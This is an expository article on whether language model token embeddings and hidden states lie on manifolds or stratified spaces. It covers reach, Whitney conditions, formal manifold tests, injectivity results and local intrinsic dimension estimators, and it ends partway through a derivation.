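# Stratified spaces and violations of the manifold hypothesis in language model embeddings

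## Manifolds, stratified spaces and language model representations

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that data with many coordinates lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions. For example, a photograph of a million pixels is one point in a million-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and the points that look like photographs may fill only a thin curved sheet. Language models also turn text into lists of numbers, and much of the research on them assumes that these lists lie on one manifold. Since 2024, several groups have argued that this assumption is wrong for the lists that a model assigns to individual words and word fragments. Most of them instead propose a stratified space, which consists of several manifolds, possibly of different dimensions, that fit together in a controlled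 way.

### From text to point clouds

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or digits. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and Llemma 7B, an open model for mathematics, has 32,016. Each token has an embedding, a row of learned numbers that is 768 long in GPT-2 and 4,096 long in Llemma 7B. Together, these rows form the embedding table. A token has the same embedding in every context, even if it has two meanings.

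A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formulas. The token $x_i$ at position $i$ enters as

$$h_i^{(0)} = e_{x_i} + p_i,$$

its embedding plus a vector for its position. (Many newer models bring the position in later, inside the attention step.) Each layer adds two corrections:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{attn}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{ff}}^{(\ell)}.$$

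The attention correction uses the vectors at other positions, while the feed-forward correction uses only the vector at position $i$. The vector a layer outputs for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. In a model that generates text from left to right, the hidden state depends on all the text up to that position, so the same token has a different hidden state in practically every context.

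A researcher therefore has two kinds of point cloud, or finite set of vectors, to measure. The embedding table is a complete cloud, with one point per token and no more to collect. Hidden states form a separate cloud for each layer, and its contents depend on the text run through the model. *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces* (2024) defines the cloud as the hidden states of every occurrence of every token in a chosen corpus, and notes that the choice of corpus determines which part of the space can be observed. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, instead kept only the last hidden state of each of 10,000 prompts.

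A result about one cloud is therefore weak evidence about the other. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, attributed the irregularity they were looking for to words with several meanings. They studied vectors that ignore context because they expected this irregularity to be weaker once a model gave each use of a word its own vector.

### Shapes that are manifolds and shapes that are not

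A manifold is a space in which every point has a neighborhood that can stretch or bend into an ordinary piece of $d$-dimensional space without tearing or gluing. The surface of a ball is a manifold of dimension $d = 2$, because a small patch around any point can flatten into a disk. The dimension stays the same throughout each connected piece. A smooth manifold also has a tangent plane at every point, and that plane turns gradually from one point to the next.

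A flat disk that includes its rim is a manifold with boundary. The rim is the boundary, and the area around any point on it looks like half a disk. Only some of the tests discussed later allow boundaries.

The reach of a surface is the largest distance within which every point near the surface has a unique closest point on it. A sphere of radius 5 has reach 5, since its center is equally far from every point of the surface and any point nearer to the surface than that has one closest point. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) proved in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that a surface with small reach bends tightly somewhere, comes close to touching itself, or does both. If two flat stretches of the same sheet run 2 millimeters apart, the reach is at most 1 millimeter, however gentle the curve that joins them. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) therefore oversimplify slightly when they equate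 low reach with high curvature in passing in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*.

If a straight wire is attached to the rim of the disk, the local dimension (the dimension around one point) is 1 on the wire and 2 inside the disk. The joint is a singular point because no neighborhood of it, however small, looks like a line or a disk. Removing the joint splits its neighborhood into a bit of wire and a bit of disk. Jakubowski and colleagues based their measure on this kind of splitting.

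Singular points are harder to detect where three pages of a book meet along the spine, because the two easiest checks both miss them. Every point on the spine is singular, but the dimension is 2 everywhere. Within distance $r$ of a spine point there are three half-disks with a total area of $\tfrac{3}{2}\pi r^2$, compared with $\pi r^2$ on a flat sheet. Both areas grow as the square of $r$, so a method that estimates dimension from the growth rate gets 2 in both places. Removing a single spine point does not disconnect the space, because the pages are still joined along the rest of the spine.

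The tip of a cone is not singular in the sense used here, because the cone can be flattened into a disk. The cone still has no tangent plane at its tip, and its reach is zero. If a second cone meets the first tip to tip, the shared point is singular in this sense. Many geometers use the word more broadly and call both points singular. The claim that "manifolds cannot have sharp points" applies only to smooth manifolds.

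### What makes a space stratified

A stratified space is a space together with a division into manifolds, called strata. Under the axiom of the frontier, a stratum that comes arbitrarily close to one point of another stratum must come arbitrarily close to every point of it. The disk and the wire therefore can't be the only two strata of the disk with the wire. The wire comes arbitrarily close to the disk at only one point, so this joint must be its own stratum, of dimension 0. The other strata are the inside of the disk, the rim without the joint, the wire without its ends, and the wire's far end. If we ignore the book's outer edges, its strata are three open pages of dimension 2 and a spine of dimension 1.

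In 1965 Hassler Whitney added two conditions on how a larger stratum approaches a smaller one. Both concern a sequence of points on the larger stratum that converges to a point $y$ on the smaller one, where the tangent planes to the larger stratum at those points also converge. Condition A requires the limiting plane to contain every direction tangent to the smaller stratum at $y$. Condition B uses a second sequence, on the smaller stratum, that also converges to $y$. If the lines joining corresponding points of the two sequences converge, the limiting line must lie in the limiting plane. Condition B implies condition A.

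The conditions also ensure that the space looks the same along each stratum. Consider the surface $y^2 = z^2x^2 - x^3$. A horizontal slice at any height $z \neq 0$ is a curve that crosses itself on the vertical axis and forms a loop of length $z^2$ in the $x$ direction. At height 0, the loop disappears and the curve has a cusp instead. If the axis is one stratum and the rest of the surface is the other, the axiom of the frontier holds, even though the surface looks different at height 0 than at neighboring points on the axis. Condition B fails at height 0 because, as $z$ approaches 0, the line from the axis to the far end of the loop stays parallel to the $x$-axis while the tangent plane at the far end becomes perpendicular to it. Making the axis point at height 0 a separate stratum fixes the problem.

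These are conditions on limits, so no finite set of vectors can confirm them, and papers on learned data tend to use looser definitions. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) defines a stratified space as a union of closed manifolds without boundary. Two of these manifolds may cross if they meet at an angle and their overlap has a lower dimension than either. The singular points are the points of overlap. The book with three pages would not qualify, because each page has a boundary at the spine. Two papers that both report "strata" may use different definitions, so it helps to check before comparing them.

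### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Papers about the shape of learned data make at least four different claims, often in similar words.

The simplest version of the manifold hypothesis is that the data lie on one smooth manifold with a single dimension. Robinson and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that most work also tacitly assumes the manifold has low curvature and no boundary. Without the assumption of low curvature, the hypothesis is nearly trivial, because a curve that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points.

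A rival claim is that the data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argued for this in the case of pictures. A handwritten 8 can plausibly vary in more ways than a handwritten 1, and there may be no path of sensible images from a 2 to an 8. They observed that a common type of image generator cannot leave gaps in what it produces. They then trained one generator per class of images and compared the set with a single generator on the same computing budget. The separate generators did better on four of five image collections. Their estimates of dimension also differed from class to class. Gaps alone would not have counted against the manifold hypothesis, since separate pieces of equal dimension still make up a manifold. (Some definitions, the one above included, even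 let separate pieces differ in dimension. The manifold hypothesis in practice means one figure for the whole data set, and that is what Brown and colleagues dispute.)

If the pieces touch, the space is stratified and has singular points. Most of the work on token embeddings claims that they form such a space.

The remaining possibility is that there is only one manifold after all, with very tight bends or near-contacts.

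| Claim | Local dimension | Between regions | As the radius shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gently curved manifold | The same everywhere | Any separate pieces have equal dimension | Neighborhoods look flat already at moderate radii |
| Disjoint union | Constant within a piece, different between pieces | Empty gaps | Neighborhoods look flat within their own piece |
| Touching strata | Can change within one connected piece | Singular points | Singular neighborhoods never come to look flat |
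| Tightly curved manifold | The same at small radii, can seem to change at larger ones | Sharp bends or near-contacts | Neighborhoods look flat, but only well below the reach |

In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) counted how many tokens lie within radius $r$ of a chosen token and plotted the count against $r$ on logarithmic axes to produce a volume-growth curve. A flat stretch in the curve means that no tokens lie at those distances, which may indicate a gap between separate pieces of the space. A change in slope suggests a change of dimension. Both interpretations depend on tokens being spread roughly evenly over the underlying space, because uneven density alone can bend the curve.

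Touching strata and tight curvature are much harder to tell apart. Two straight lines that cross at the origin satisfy $xy = 0$ and have a singular point there. The curve $xy = 0.0002$ has two smooth branches that come close but never meet, so it is a manifold, with a reach of 0.02. If the data points are about 0.1 apart, no measurement on them will distinguish the two shapes. More data near the crossing would help, but no more can be collected for an embedding table. Martinez and colleagues assign the crossing lines a reach of zero, even though each line alone is smooth, so in theory the two shapes are always distinct. In a finite sample, telling them apart depends on whether the reach is smaller than the spacing of the points. Robinson and colleagues accept this ambiguity in their 2025 paper, where an "irregularity" at a token can be either a singular point or a place of high curvature.

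### Why the assumption is popular, and who has disputed it

The manifold hypothesis helps explain why deep learning works. The amount of data needed to learn a pattern can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells to fill in 3 dimensions and 10^768 in 768 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer report that many researchers attribute part of the success of neural networks to data having few underlying dimensions, which avoids this growth, but that the hypothesis is still debated.

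The manifold hypothesis is also convenient for analysis. Dimensionality reduction methods can fit a smooth surface to data, though they will produce one whether or not the data came from one. Interpolating between data points makes sense if there is a surface to move along. Researchers can also summarize a whole embedding table with a single number, its intrinsic dimension, but that number is meaningful only if the dimension is about the same throughout the table.

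The manifold hypothesis has two parts, that the dimension is low and that the space is a manifold. Jakubowski and colleagues disputed only the second. In November 2020 they argued that a word with several meanings joins points that should be separate. For example, the vector for "mole" should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", which should not be close to each other. So even if meanings formed a manifold, words would form a pinched manifold, with a singularity at every ambiguous word.

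In October 2024, Robinson, Dey and Sweet directly challenged the manifold hypothesis for the tokens of large language models, concluding that the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B were all stratified. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) proposed in February 2025 that the embeddings language models produce are similarly stratified, with strata that might correspond to subject areas or concepts. In March, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) tried to recover the structure of Llemma 7B's token space from the model's responses alone. It takes every stratum to have dimension 14 or less in a 4,096-dimensional space, so it does not dispute that the token space is low-dimensional. In April, Robinson, Dey and Chiang introduced a formal statistical test of the manifold hypothesis and found violations in all four models they tried. By July,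 *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) had extended the claim to a transformer that plays a simple game.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, August 2026) offers the main competing interpretation. It traces the very high dimensions reported around single tokens to a hub, a small group of unusually short rows that are among the nearest neighbors of very many others. In April, Schulte and Rügamer had raised the more basic objection that any finite set of points has dimension zero, so strictly there is nothing to estimate.

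Anyone testing or judging such a claim has to start with that objection and with the test that Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan published in 2016 for whether data lie near a manifold of given reach. The estimate of dimension around a single token and the check for short rows come next, because any distortion in the distances also affects a formal test of neighborhoods. The results from the four models can then be interpreted, but they don't show what kind of irregularity a rejection has found. Identifying it requires methods that look for singular points directly and methods that divide a cloud into parts of different dimension. Hidden states need separate treatment because they are a different cloud. The practical questions follow, namely whether singular tokens make a model's output unstable and whether sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's internal activations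 from a large dictionary of directions, suit data of this shape. All of these steps are needed before deciding which of the four claims the evidence supports.

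## Whether a finite vocabulary can have a manifold structure at all

An embedding table contains finitely many points, so there is a smallest distance between distinct points. A ball around any token with a radius below that distance contains only that token. Since a single point is a zero-dimensional space, every embedding table is a manifold of dimension 0. Schulte and Rügamer's objection is therefore correct, though limited in scope.

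A finite set of tokens also lies on manifolds of other dimensions. For example, the 32,016 rows of Llemma 7B's embedding table can be joined in any order by straight lines, with the corners rounded off. If two segments cross, a slight shift separates them, since there is ample room in 4,096 dimensions. The result is a smooth one-dimensional manifold that passes through every token. Similar constructions produce smooth manifolds of every dimension from 2 to 4,095.

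So "the tokens lie on a manifold" is true of every vocabulary, even one with randomly generated vectors, which makes the claim uninformative. Taken literally, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, the title of Robinson and colleagues' 2025 paper, is false, because no finite set can violate the hypothesis in this bare form. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis must therefore both mean something stronger.

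### Limits on bending, size and noise

The curve through all the tokens seems contrived because it has to turn thousands of times, and requiring a minimum reach restricts that turning. Consider a flat disk of radius 1 and a closed curve inside it with a reach of at least 0.1. The strip within 0.1 of the curve can't overlap itself, because points in the overlap would not have a unique closest point on the curve. The strip's area is 0.2 times the curve's length and has to fit into a disk of radius 1.1, so the curve is at most 19 long. The points within 0.01 of it then cover at most 12 percent of the original disk. Of 10,000 points scattered evenly over the disk, such a curve can come within 0.01 of at most about 1,200.

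In 4,096 dimensions, a curve has far more room to wind without bending sharply, so a limit on reach excludes much less. The claim then also needs a limit on total length (or on area or volume, for higher-dimensional manifolds). It also needs a tolerance for noise, since learned vectors rarely lie exactly on such a manifold.

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, combined these limits into a decision problem. They assume that the data are independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{P}$ on a ball of radius 1. $\mathcal{G}(d,V,\tau)$ stands for the collection of smooth $d$-dimensional manifolds without boundary in that ball whose volume is at most $V$ and whose reach is at least $\tau$. The misfit of a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is the mean squared distance from the data to it:

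$$\operatorname{misfit}(\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{dist}(X,\mathcal{M})^2\right],$$

where $X$ is a random draw from $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws.

The user chooses $d$, $V$, $\tau$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the test reports one of two findings:

- Some manifold in $\mathcal{G}(d,\,CV,\,\tau/C)$ has a misfit of at most $C\varepsilon$.
- No manifold in $\mathcal{G}(d,\,V/C,\,C\tau)$ has a misfit of at most $\varepsilon/C$.

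At least one of these findings is always true, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the test returns a true one. The constant $C$, which depends only on $d$, loosens every limit in the positive finding and tightens every limit in the negative one. For borderline data, both findings are therefore true, and the test may return either.

Robinson and colleagues complain that the paper leaves out the values of key constants, which makes the test impossible to use in practice. A small example supports them. Suppose a user asks about surfaces ($d=2$) with $V=1$ and $\tau=0.1$. If $C$ were 3, the negative finding would rule out only closed surfaces with an area of at most 0.33 and a reach of at least 0.3. No such surface exists, because the smallest closed surface with that reach is a sphere of radius 0.3, which has an area of 1.13. The negative finding would therefore be true of any data, so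 a user who doesn't know $C$ can't tell whether a report of "no manifold" is informative.

Knowing the constants would not be enough to rescue the test, however. The guarantee requires a number of points of the order of

$$n=\varepsilon^{-2}\left[N_p\ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)\right],\qquad N_p=V\tau^{-d}+V(\varepsilon\tau)^{-d/2}.$$

For the surface in the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 200 billion points, and the bound on the number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with $n$. These figures allow for the worst possible distribution, so other distributions may need far fewer points and operations. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes the result as a theoretical framework, which seems right. The 2018 paper looks for a set of manifolds, on the grounds that real data are more likely to fit several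 than one. The test of Fefferman and colleagues allows only one dimension $d$ at a time. A correct negative result would therefore not distinguish touching strata from separate pieces of different dimensions, or either from a shapeless cloud.

### Tokens as a sample

The guarantee also depends on independent draws, but the tokens in a vocabulary are not drawn at random. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* nevertheless treats them as a finite sample from a distribution on some subspace of the embedding space. The aim is to find the smallest subspace, and the distribution with the fewest free parameters, that can account for the sample. Claims about dimension are then about the subspace, and the embedding table is only evidence about it.

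The two requirements conflict. The smallest subspace that contains the tokens is the set of tokens itself, but describing it for Llemma 7B takes all 131,137,536 numbers in the embedding table. A smooth surface may take fewer numbers, but it also includes many points that are not tokens. How many of these points to accept for a shorter description is a modeling choice, and different choices can lead to different dimensions.

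The sampling view is easier to accept for the photographs of a car analysed in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022). The photographs come from an existing image collection and were taken 5 degrees apart around a circle. Each has 110,592 pixels. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced the photographs to points in three dimensions, and these lie along an irregular loop. The set is finite, but anyone with the car and a camera could take a picture from an angle in between and check whether the new point falls on the loop. The same check isn't possible for token embeddings, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog" to look up.

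The usual way of building a vocabulary is also far from random sampling. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a corpus into a new token. Running the procedure again on the same corpus gives the same vocabulary. A merged token can enter the vocabulary only after both of its parts have, so the presence of one token can guarantee the presence of others.

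Training then makes the vectors depend on one another. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to score candidates for the next token. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the rest, by amounts that depend on the whole table. In models with separate input and output tables, the vectors still adapt to layers they share.

Robinson and colleagues found significantly different irregular tokens in Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and attributed the difference to training because they took the two vocabularies to be identical. The vocabularies are not quite identical, since Mistral 7B has 32,000 tokens and Llemma 7B has 32,016. If training does explain the difference, any space that the vectors sample belongs to one trained model and not to the language. Treating the vectors as samples may still be a useful approximation, but a probability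 calculated for independent draws, whether it is $1-\delta$ or a p-value, needs a separate argument before it applies to a vocabulary.

It is possible to do without sampling altogether. Fefferman and colleagues also pose their question for a fixed list of $N$ points, with the misfit

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{dist}(x_i,\mathcal{M})^2.$$

Asking whether some manifold within the chosen limits passes close to the rows suits an embedding table better, because the table contains every token. The question then has a yes-or-no answer, but that answer applies only to the rows, and volume-growth curves still depend on how evenly the tokens are spread.

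### Manifolds from latent variables

Whiteley and colleagues replace independent data points with a weaker assumption. In their model, data point $i$ has an unobserved location $Z_i$ in some space $\mathcal{Z}$, such as the camera's position on the circle. Coordinate $j$ is a random function $X_j$ on that space, and the observed value is

$$Y_{ij}=X_j(Z_i)+\sigma E_{ij},$$

where the last term is noise. The locations are independent draws. The data points are not, because they all pass through the same random functions. An embedding table, whose rows all come out of one training run, resembles this more than it resembles a set of independent draws.

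The manifold follows from the model. Let $f(z,z')$ be the expected product $X_j(z)X_j(z')$, averaged over the coordinates. If $f$ is continuous, there is a map $\phi$ from locations to vectors such that $f(z,z')$ is the inner product of $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$. Under further conditions, Whiteley and colleagues prove that the principal component scores of the data, after scaling and rotation, all lie close to the points $\phi(Z_i)$ with high probability. If the values of $f$ also distinguish every pair of locations, $\phi$ is a homeomorphism (a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse), so its image $\phi(\mathcal{Z})$ has the same topology as $\mathcal{Z}$.

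It is doubtful whether the theorem applies to embedding tables. Its guarantee holds when there are many more coordinates than points, but GPT-2 has 768 coordinates for 50,257 points. The paper uses simulations to examine cases with fewer coordinates than points. The theorem's model also assumes that the random functions are independent of one another, and training gives no reason to expect that.

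Even where the theorem applies, it preserves whatever shape $\mathcal{Z}$ has. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is a disk with a wire attached, so is the image. The paper would still call that image a topological manifold, because it uses the term for anything that locally matches $\mathcal{Z}$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ has only $m$ elements, the model produces $m$ noisy clusters. If a token's latent variable is simply its identity, $m$ is the vocabulary size and the finite-set objection applies again.

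Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to one feature of a hidden state at a time. They define a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them, and suppose that a continuous one-to-one map takes each value to a direction in the model's representation. Values that form a circle then appear as a loop, values that form an interval appear as a curve, and $m$ separate values appear as $m$ points.

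One example from Modell and colleagues is the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2. They isolated the part of each hidden state that represents the year, linked each point to its 10 nearest neighbors, and ranked the points by distance from 1900 along those links. The rank correlation with the calendar was above 0.99. They describe the years as an interval from 1900 to 1999, but 100 separate values in the right order would give the same correlation. Treating the years as an interval adds information only if it predicts where something in between would fall, such as a phrase for the middle of 1950. Their main theorem has the same limitation because it relates the length of a path through the feature's values to the length of the matching path in the representation, and a set of separate values contains only paths that stay at one point.

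### From tokens to text

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* treats the vocabulary as a finite set and places the manifold among the hidden states instead. Its central hypothesis is that all the hidden states a layer can produce, from texts of every length, lie on a smooth, compact, connected manifold of low dimension. Tokens divide this manifold into regions, and each token's region consists of the hidden states for which it gets the highest score as the next token.

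The paper tests this on six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. By one of its two methods, the estimated dimension peaks at 19 to 22, compared with 768 to 2,048 coordinates, and the estimated curvature is low in every layer. Each layer contributes only about 1,800 hidden states, which cover a 20-dimensional space very sparsely.

The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper. It puts the token embeddings on a smooth manifold at layer 0, yet the paper accepts Robinson and colleagues' finding that these embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis, and suggests that the later layers create the manifold. The paper also describes each layer as a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse) from one layer's manifold to the next. A diffeomorphism preserves dimension, so it could not produce the rise and fall in dimension that the paper reports. The paper's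 discussion of failures is more useful. It requires the hidden states only to stay within some distance of a manifold, and it proposes a way to check for failure. If the estimated dimension changes significantly with the radius of the neighborhood, the data do not lie on a single well-defined manifold.

Moving to hidden states does not remove the discreteness either. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, and all such sequences can be numbered, so text can produce only countably many hidden states. A manifold of dimension 1 or more has uncountably many points, so text can never fill one.

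A smooth closed curve can pass through any finite set of points, but not through every countably infinite set. The points of a square whose coordinates are both fractions are countable, but they come arbitrarily close to every point of the square, so no smooth closed curve can contain them all. For the same reason, a manifold hypothesis about texts of every length is not trivially true, because a compact manifold that contains the hidden states must also contain every point that they accumulate around. A limit on length makes the hypothesis trivial. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which allows about $10^{4814}$ prompts, and a smooth curve can pass through all of their hidden states because their number is finite.

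A researcher can also feed a model vectors that are not the embedding of any token. The hidden states vary continuously with these vectors, so they form a continuous space by construction, but this space includes states that no text can produce, and its dimension need not be low.

### Whether different prompts reach different hidden states

Although prompts are discrete, one can still ask whether two of them ever produce the same hidden state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability 1, no two different prompts produce the same last-token hidden state. Their theorem covers models that read text from left to right, have a maximum prompt length, and use components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It assumes that the starting parameters are drawn at random from a distribution with a density,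 and it holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They construct parameters that give the two prompts different hidden states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting parameters therefore avoid a collision with probability 1. Training preserves this, because a gradient step can't map a set of positive volume to a set of volume zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the parameters that cause a collision for at least one pair still form a set of volume zero.

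von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, calls the finite number of prompts crucial. His result that the collision-free parameters form an open set does need it. The probability does not, since countably many sets of volume zero also add up to volume zero. What a model with no length limit could lose is any minimum distance between hidden states.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits caused no collisions. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves to 4 bits,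 a few collisions appeared, as expected, since coarse rounding can merge nearby vectors.

Exact injectivity also fails because hidden states are stored with finite precision. A GPT-2 hidden state stored as 768 numbers of 16 bits each has at most about $10^{3699}$ possible values. There are more possible prompts than that, so some prompts must share a hidden state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about real numbers with unlimited precision.

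In that idealized setting, a hidden state uniquely determines its prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from this result and treats recovering the prompt efficiently as the remaining difficulty. But injectivity doesn't imply any particular shape. A table of 32,016 random vectors is also injective, as long as no two rows are equal. Prompts are separate points, so every map from them is continuous and has no small neighborhoods of prompts to preserve. Injectivity also doesn't put a lower limit on reach, because two hidden states can differ and still be extremely close. Von Strauss measured the distance between hidden states per differing token and found that, in the worst cases, it shrinks as prompts get longer.

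### What a well-posed claim must name

A claim that tokens or hidden states do or do not lie on a manifold needs five things before anyone can test it.

| To name | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | The embedding table of a given model, or the hidden states of a given layer on a given corpus, with any rescaling | Readers apply a result about one cloud to another |
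| Scale | The range of radii that the claim covers | At small enough radii, every finite cloud has dimension 0 |
| Reach | The smallest reach allowed, with limits on dimension and volume | A smooth curve passes through every point |
| Noise | The distance from the manifold that still counts as a fit | An exact fit is unrealistic, and a loose one accepts anything |
| Sampling model | What the points are a sample of, or that the cloud is complete | Probabilities and p-values have no clear meaning |

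For example, someone could claim that the rows of Llemma 7B's table, after division by the length of the longest row, have a mean squared distance of at most 0.001 from a manifold of dimension 14 with a stated volume and reach. The tolerance also sets the scale, since typical deviations of up to about 0.03 count as noise. This claim doesn't require a sampling model, because it is only about the rows. A claim that the local dimension is 14 around most tokens requires both a sampling model and the radii used to measure the dimension.

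## Estimating the dimension around a single token

Doubling the radius of a disk multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$, so we can find the dimension of the space around a point from how the volume of a ball centered there grows with its radius. We can't measure volume directly in a token space, so we count the tokens inside the ball instead. This count grows in proportion to the volume if the tokens are spread evenly over the space.

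### From counts to a slope

Suppose that $n$ tokens are a sample from a $d$-dimensional manifold, with density $f(x)$ near a chosen token $x$. A small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ has volume $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The number of tokens in it is about

$$N(r)\approx n f(x) V_d\, r^d,$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\log N(r)\approx \log\big(n f(x)V_d\big)+d\log r.$$

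This is the volume-growth curve, and under these conditions it is a straight line with slope $d$. The density and the number of tokens affect only its height. If 20 tokens lie within 0.5 of $x$ and 60 lie within 0.6, the slope is $\log 3/\log 1.2$, or about 6.

The estimate requires the ball to be nearly flat and the density inside it to be nearly constant. If the density rises away from the token, the outer part of the ball holds more tokens than it would at constant density and the slope comes out too high; if the density falls, the slope comes out too low. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) add curvature, edges and correlation between points as sources of error. They expected these errors to grow with the size of the neighborhood, but in their comparisons the errors did not always grow.

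### The regression with a curvature term

In their 2024 study, Robinson and colleagues started from a more exact formula for the volume of a small ball:

$$v=K r^d\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Ric}}{6(d+2)}\,r^2+O(r^4)\right).$$

$K$ is a constant, and $\mathrm{Ric}$ is the Ricci scalar curvature, which describes how the volume of a small ball departs from that of a flat one. It is positive on a sphere, where balls are smaller than flat ones, and negative on a saddle, where they are larger. Taking logarithms gives

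$$\log v=\log K+d\log r-\frac{\mathrm{Ric}}{6(d+2)}\,r^2+O(r^4).$$

For each token, they sorted the distances $r_1<r_2<\dots$ to the other tokens. The ball that just reaches the $k$-th nearest token contains $k$ tokens, so $k$ stands in for the volume. Regressing $\log k$ on $\log r_k$ gives the estimated dimension $\hat d$ as the slope and $\log \hat K$ as the intercept. They then estimated the curvature from what the line leaves over:

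$$\widehat{\mathrm{Ric}}=\operatorname{mean}\left\{\frac{6(\hat d+2)}{r^2}\left(\log \hat K+\hat d\log r-\log v\right)\right\},$$

after a small correction to $\hat K$ for the bias that taking logarithms introduces. A volume-growth curve that bends upward indicates negative curvature, and one that bends downward indicates positive curvature.

The fit uses only a band of neighbors, because counts of a few tokens are noisy and very large balls reach into curved regions or other strata. Robinson and colleagues began the band at 10 tokens for GPT-2, 100 for Llemma 7B and 150 for Mistral 7B. They report that the right band "depends delicately" on the individual curve, but don't say where it ends. They also moved the start to keep out points from other strata, which presupposes the strata they were using the curves to find.

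The late starts for Llemma and Mistral occur because the nearest 100 to 150 tokens all lie at practically the same distance, so the curves they plotted begin with a vertical stretch. They suspect that rounding of the coordinates causes this. A group of very short vectors would produce the same pattern, because any given token is about equally far from all vectors close to zero.

### Estimates from ratios of distances

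Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, looked for the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. Let $T_j$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbor. If the density is constant out to $T_k$, each of the $k-1$ nearer neighbors is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $T_k$. The fraction of the ball's volume that lies closer to $x$ than such a neighbor is $(T_j/T_k)^d$, and it takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. It follows that $\log(T_k/T_j)$ has an average of $1/d$, which leads to the estimator

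$$\hat d_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose a token's five nearest neighbors lie at distances 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. Dividing the fifth distance by each of the other four and taking logarithms gives 0.223, 0.128, 0.073 and 0.030. Their mean is 0.1135, and the estimated dimension is its reciprocal, 8.8. Levina and Bickel show that dividing the sum of the logarithms by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes a bias, which lowers the estimate to 6.6. The standard deviation of the corrected estimate is about $d/\sqrt{k-3}$, or 4.7 here. With 20 neighbors, the standard deviation is still 24 percent of the dimension, so an estimate for a single token is rough even when every assumption holds.

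The density cancels out of the ratios, so *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) treats it as a nuisance parameter, which appears in the derivation but does not need to be known. The density must still be constant out to the $k$-th neighbor.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced that requirement as far as possible. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ of each point's distances to its second and first neighbors. With constant density, the volume of the ball out to the first neighbor and the volume of the shell between the two neighbors are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. Their ratio, $\mu^d-1$, therefore has a distribution that doesn't involve the density. The probability that $\mu$ is at most a given value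 is

$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log\mu}.$$

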